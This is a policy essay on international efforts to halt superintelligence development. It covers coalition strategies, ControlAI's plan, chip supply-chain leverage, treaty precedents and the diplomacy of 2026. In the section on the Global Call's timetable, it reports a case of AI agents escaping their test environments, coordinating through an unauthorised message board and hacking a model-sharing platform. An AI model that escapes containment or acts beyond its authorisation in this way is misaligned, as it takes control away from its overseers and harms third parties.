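The United States has already shown that it will restrict foreigners' access to AI. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable both. Coalition members would already have restricted American AI services themselves, so an American threat to withdraw those services would probably have the most effect on countries still deciding whether to join.

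The author who took part in the online discussion accepted the objection and said that the first version of the plan had not dealt with it. One possible remedy was a very heavy penalty for members that defected, but the author relied mainly on leaders' conviction. A better trade deal might easily tempt away leaders who had signed for superficial reasons, but it would be of little use to leaders who believed that even the best outcome of a race was an American ASI that effectively dismantled their own state.

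The penalty for defectors is the weaker answer because the remaining members would have to impose it, and in the example above, losing France alone would leave the bloc smaller than the authors thought necessary for leverage. The argument from conviction is better, but the agreement would then need a group of governments with a fifth of the world's economy and a fifth of its people, all convinced enough to turn down a good offer.

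Leicht thinks this is out of reach. Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence the leading powers from outside, but thinks its account shows that the strategy cannot work. In Leicht's view, the strategy has no off-ramps, and any member that defects stands to gain a great deal. Leicht also argues that middle-power governments are overstretched, with no resources to spare for a global mission, and should look after their own economies and prepare for the misuse of AI that others build.

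The authors would deny that they are asking for altruism, since they think the survival of these states is at stake. Whether the plan looks like self-interest or self-sacrifice depends almost entirely on how likely a government thinks ASI is and what it expects ASI to do. Leicht concedes that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, and might try to halt AI development if its economic effects became bad enough. Leicht calls such an attempt "economically suicidal", but the possibility suggests that a coalition could form out of anger over lost jobs and tax revenue as well as fear of extinction.

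### A Narrow Path

ControlAI's earlier plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), relies less on confrontation. In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions meant to prevent ASI for 20 years, backed by an international treaty. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and require licences for the most powerful models. In Phase 1, they would create international institutions to stop rivalry between states, or development by a rogue state or group, from causing these controls to collapse. In Phase 2, once the danger was contained, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

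Any country could pass the Phase 0 laws without waiting for others, but the 20-year halt depends on the countries where companies build frontier AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the plan needs strong national policies "in all major AI players". Miotti also said the 20-year figure is partly a way to test the plan, because people have to ask whether a set of measures would hold that long.

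The plan's main incentive is a share of the benefits. Miotti described the goal of Phase 1 as an oversight system that is "beneficial for all participants", and stressed that countries could keep developing other kinds of AI during the halt. Phase 1 also includes GUARD, a joint international research project that members could join. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would similarly allow very high-risk AI only in an international joint laboratory.

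In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, David Wood (2024), who had chaired a public discussion of the plan, called the Phase 0 measures as good a starting point as any. He insisted that a global agreement "absolutely needs to include both the USA and China", because leaving out either would restart the race. But he also hoped to inspire "a coalition of the willing", so for some supporters the coalition and the global agreement are different stages of the same plan.

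### Would Phase 0 work in China?

A participant in a policy exercise that ControlAI co-hosted examined what would happen if China did sign. Phase 0 relies on national regulators that are reasonably independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. Chinese regulators lack this independence. In 2020 they blocked the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, under pressure from central authorities alarmed by its founder's criticism of financial regulation. An AI regulator under similar pressure could overlook what a favoured laboratory was doing.

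Local government is another weak point, because officials win promotion by delivering growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a successful AI company would have the same reasons to delay inspections or soften their results.

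National leaders might also change their minds. As long as China needs foreign chips, losing access to them is a serious penalty for breaking an agreement. As it learns to make its own, the penalty shrinks, and China could sign now and leave later. The critic points out that *A Narrow Path* deals with this risk only in Phase 1, when the treaty is already in place. The critic recommends including sanctions and rewards from the start. The same reasoning applies to the United States, which already depends less on other countries. The critic suggests it may be the bigger obstacle.

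The critic does not think the problems are hopeless. China's nuclear power industry has a good record, and international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the party. Strong central control could even help if the leadership wanted the rules to work.

The critique matters for every plan in which China eventually signs, including those that start with a coalition of other states. MIRI's draft partly avoids the problem by putting American inspectors in Chinese data centres, so it relies less on Chinese regulators. But Beijing would find that much harder to accept than a promise to regulate its own companies.

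### ControlAI's requests to governments

By June 2026 ControlAI was asking the United States to go first. Miotti, its founder and chief executive, wrote in an essay that Washington should prohibit ASI at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere and work with other countries on an agreement. Members would stop anyone from building ASI on their territory and respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti did not repeat the middle-power agreement's claim of a right to self-defence, set a minimum membership or say whether China would have to join at the start.

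ControlAI has helped to write a plan for pressuring the United States from outside and has also asked the United States to lead. These positions are consistent if the aim is to begin with whichever governments can be persuaded. If the United States led the coalition, it would no longer try to draw members away one by one, and the coalition would control most advanced chip design. China would then be the main holdout, and many of the difficulties of a halt without China would remain.

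Miotti also points to smaller countries, where support is easier to find. More than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and Canada have warned of the extinction risk from ASI and called for binding limits, up to a ban. Neither government has adopted their position. Miotti concedes that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

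## The evidence on chips, earlier treaties and the diplomacy of 2026

### Leverage over AI chips

The supply chain for AI chips is the best source of leverage for a coalition without the United States, because several of the hardest steps in that chain take place in countries that might join.

| Step | Main companies | How soon a refusal to supply would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Middle powers have little to withhold |
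| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Within months, once stocks run out |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Years, or sooner if ASML also stopped servicing existing machines |

TSMC makes nearly all the advanced AI chips that American companies design. Its factory in Arizona has begun producing some of them, but most of TSMC's advanced output still comes from Taiwan. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography.

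Which countries join therefore matters more than how large they are. The European Union and India could launch the middle-power agreement alone, but they would control only one company in the table, ASML, whose refusal would take the longest to have an effect. Taiwan and South Korea have a small fraction of their population but could do far more damage.

Even a complete cut-off would leave the United States with the chips it already has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found about 75% of the computing power in its dataset in the United States, 15% in China and the remaining 10% elsewhere. The dataset covered only part of the world's capacity and is more than a year old, but the gap is too large for these limitations to matter much here.

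Suppose that no new chips reached the United States, that a tenth of its existing ones failed each year, and that its capacity would otherwise have doubled annually. After three years it would have 0.9³ ≈ 73% of its original capacity instead of eight times as much. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three a year, however, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the surviving chips could do what would once have taken 27 × 0.73 ≈ 20 times the original stock. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower with fewer chips for experiments, but an embargo of this kind would still delay American developers without stopping them.

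The countries with the most leverage also depend heavily on the United States. American troops are stationed in South Korea, Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. ASML builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and TSMC needs American equipment and design software. US export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, and the United States used them to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. These rules can block sales to China but can't force ASML or TSMC to sell to American customers. If the allies refused to allow those sales, the obvious American reply would be to withhold parts, which would slow chipmaking everywhere. Supporters of a halt might welcome that, but the allied governments would be wrecking some of their most valuable companies.

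A Dutch case shows how quickly retaliation can work. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks after issuing it.

Chip controls work better against China when the United States leads them. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has withheld ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies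 rent. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, but noted that it had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop them.

The evidence on leverage therefore favours MIRI's position. Middle powers could make a ban much stronger if the United States supported it. Without US support, they could make an American ASI programme slower and more expensive, but they probably couldn't end it.

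### What earlier treaties achieved

The Global Call cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons as precedents. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which MIRI uses as its standard for membership, began instead with an agreement between the superpowers.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1999 | 2021 | 1970 |
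| Entry-into-force threshold | Any 40 states | Any 50 states | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others |
| Members | About 160 | More than 70 | About 190 |
| Main non-parties | United States, Russia, China, India | All nine nuclear-armed states | India, Pakistan, Israel; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

The landmine treaty is the most encouraging precedent for the Global Call. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a ban, and 122 did. The Global Call set a deadline about fifteen months away, but no government had offered to host negotiations when it started.

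Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing mines has fallen from over fifty to about a dozen. *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by campaigners, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. The treaty seems to have influenced the United States, which never joined but barely used anti-personnel mines for decades.

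Much of this progress has since been lost. Casualties rose to 6,279 in 2024, and Myanmar, which is not a party to the treaty, had the most. The United States sent mines to Ukraine that year. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. A ban among willing states can therefore reduce harm for many years and still lose members when a non-party threatens them.

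The nuclear ban has achieved much less. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so its members had no nuclear weapons to give up. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, and China is building more. Supporters hope the treaty will make the weapons less acceptable, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make them, but there is little evidence that it has led to the removal of any warheads.

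The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record, though it required less of the superpowers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes, and both gave in because they needed American protection. The two now make most of the world's AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, but given this history, they probably have less leverage over Washington than their market share suggests.

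The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports both sides. Ireland, a small country with no prospect of building a bomb, proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union, whose support made the treaty effective, submitted identical drafts nine years later. France and China joined only in 1992, so the treaty worked for two decades without two of the five states it allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

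Superpower membership does not guarantee that a treaty will work, either. The Soviet Union helped to bring the Biological Weapons Convention into force in 1975, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspections that might have caught it. This history supports MIRI's insistence on verification as much as its insistence on including both leading powers.

Whether this applies to AI depends on how harm accumulates. If the states that lay half the world's mines stop, roughly half the harm goes away, whatever the others do. Mass surveillance and chatbots that pose as human are similar, since each government that bans them protects some people.

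For ASI the relevant number is the chance that anyone builds it. Take ten developers, and suppose that two leaders each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and eight followers each have a 1% chance, all independent of one another. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.8² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 41%.

It falls to 36% if only the eight followers stop, and to about 8% if only the two leaders stop, although the 8% would rise as the followers caught up. With numbers like these, a ban that misses the leaders achieves very little even if it covers most countries, while one that covers only the leaders helps temporarily.

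Self-replicating AI and AI that helps to make biological weapons are closer to ASI than to landmines, because a single failure could spread. The landmine precedent is good evidence for starting with willing states when limiting many uses of AI, but poor evidence for taking that approach to a ban on ASI.

### The Global Call's timetable

The Global Call proposed that states endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026. The states there produced a voluntary declaration that covered access to AI and its economic benefits but contained no red lines. Both the United States and China supported it.

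The UN's scientific panel published its first findings in July. It warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This gave diplomats a real case of loss of control to discuss. But the Call had envisaged a brief explaining which red lines states could verify, and an account of an incident doesn't settle that.

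The Geneva dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities. The General Assembly had designed it to end with a summary by the co-chairs, so even strong support for red lines would not have committed anyone to them.

The campaign fared better in September. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, according to AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China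 were not among them.

That group is the closest thing yet to a coalition of the willing. It includes the Netherlands, ASML's home country, but asking for safety measures is a much smaller commitment than refusing to sell lithography machines. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but argued that the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions.

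Two days later France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems to verify compliance. The proposal would include the leading powers from the start by requiring little of them, since they have already renounced biological weapons.

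### The American and Chinese positions

The United States opposes the kind of agreement the Global Call wants. At the Security Council, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". When Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump also rejected global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

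China says it wants global rules. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026, in Chinese) reports a speech to the Council by China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, who said the UN should be the main channel and called for a governance framework with broad consensus. Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and condemned exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides. He was clearly criticizing American technology policy, but his objection would also apply to a middle-power bloc that embargoed non-members. Beijing would find it easier to support a text that went through the General Assembly than one from such a bloc.

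China is also building its own institutions. Fu promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A coalition that needs a fifth of the world's population would seek members among many of the same governments.

None of this commits China to stopping anything. Fu said humans must keep the final decision over military AI and asked for better regulation and emergency response, but did not propose a ban on ASI. The United States and China disagree about whether the UN should write rules, and neither has offered to limit what its own companies build.

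The United States and China have made more progress with each other. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. In September they added a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI in general. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The passages on AI include no prohibitions or inspections.

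After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. If both sides mean it, this goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

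The arrangement resembles the first steps of Scher and colleagues' path to a full agreement, but one would also expect it from two governments that want to avoid accidents while they race. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, so the arrangement is weak evidence that a halt is closer.

### The end-2026 deadline

The Global Call will almost certainly miss its deadline. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He is unlikely to have asked for this if states were close to an agreement. His timetable ends almost a year after the Call's deadline, and he leaves office on 31 December.

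The framework might not contain red lines either. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres suggested countries start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, which sounds more like ordinary regulation. Guterres is closer to MIRI on pauses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported his warning in September that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem.

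The year's events support the Call's position that states can organise without the leading powers. More than 20 governments asked for binding measures while the US government was rejecting global rules. But they have not yet begun negotiating a treaty, and nothing suggests they have changed American policy.

Participants at the Barbados summit supported an initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. The summit's official call to action included more investment in AI capacity for countries in the Global South. Any coalition that wants these countries to accept prohibitions will probably have to offer them computing power in return.
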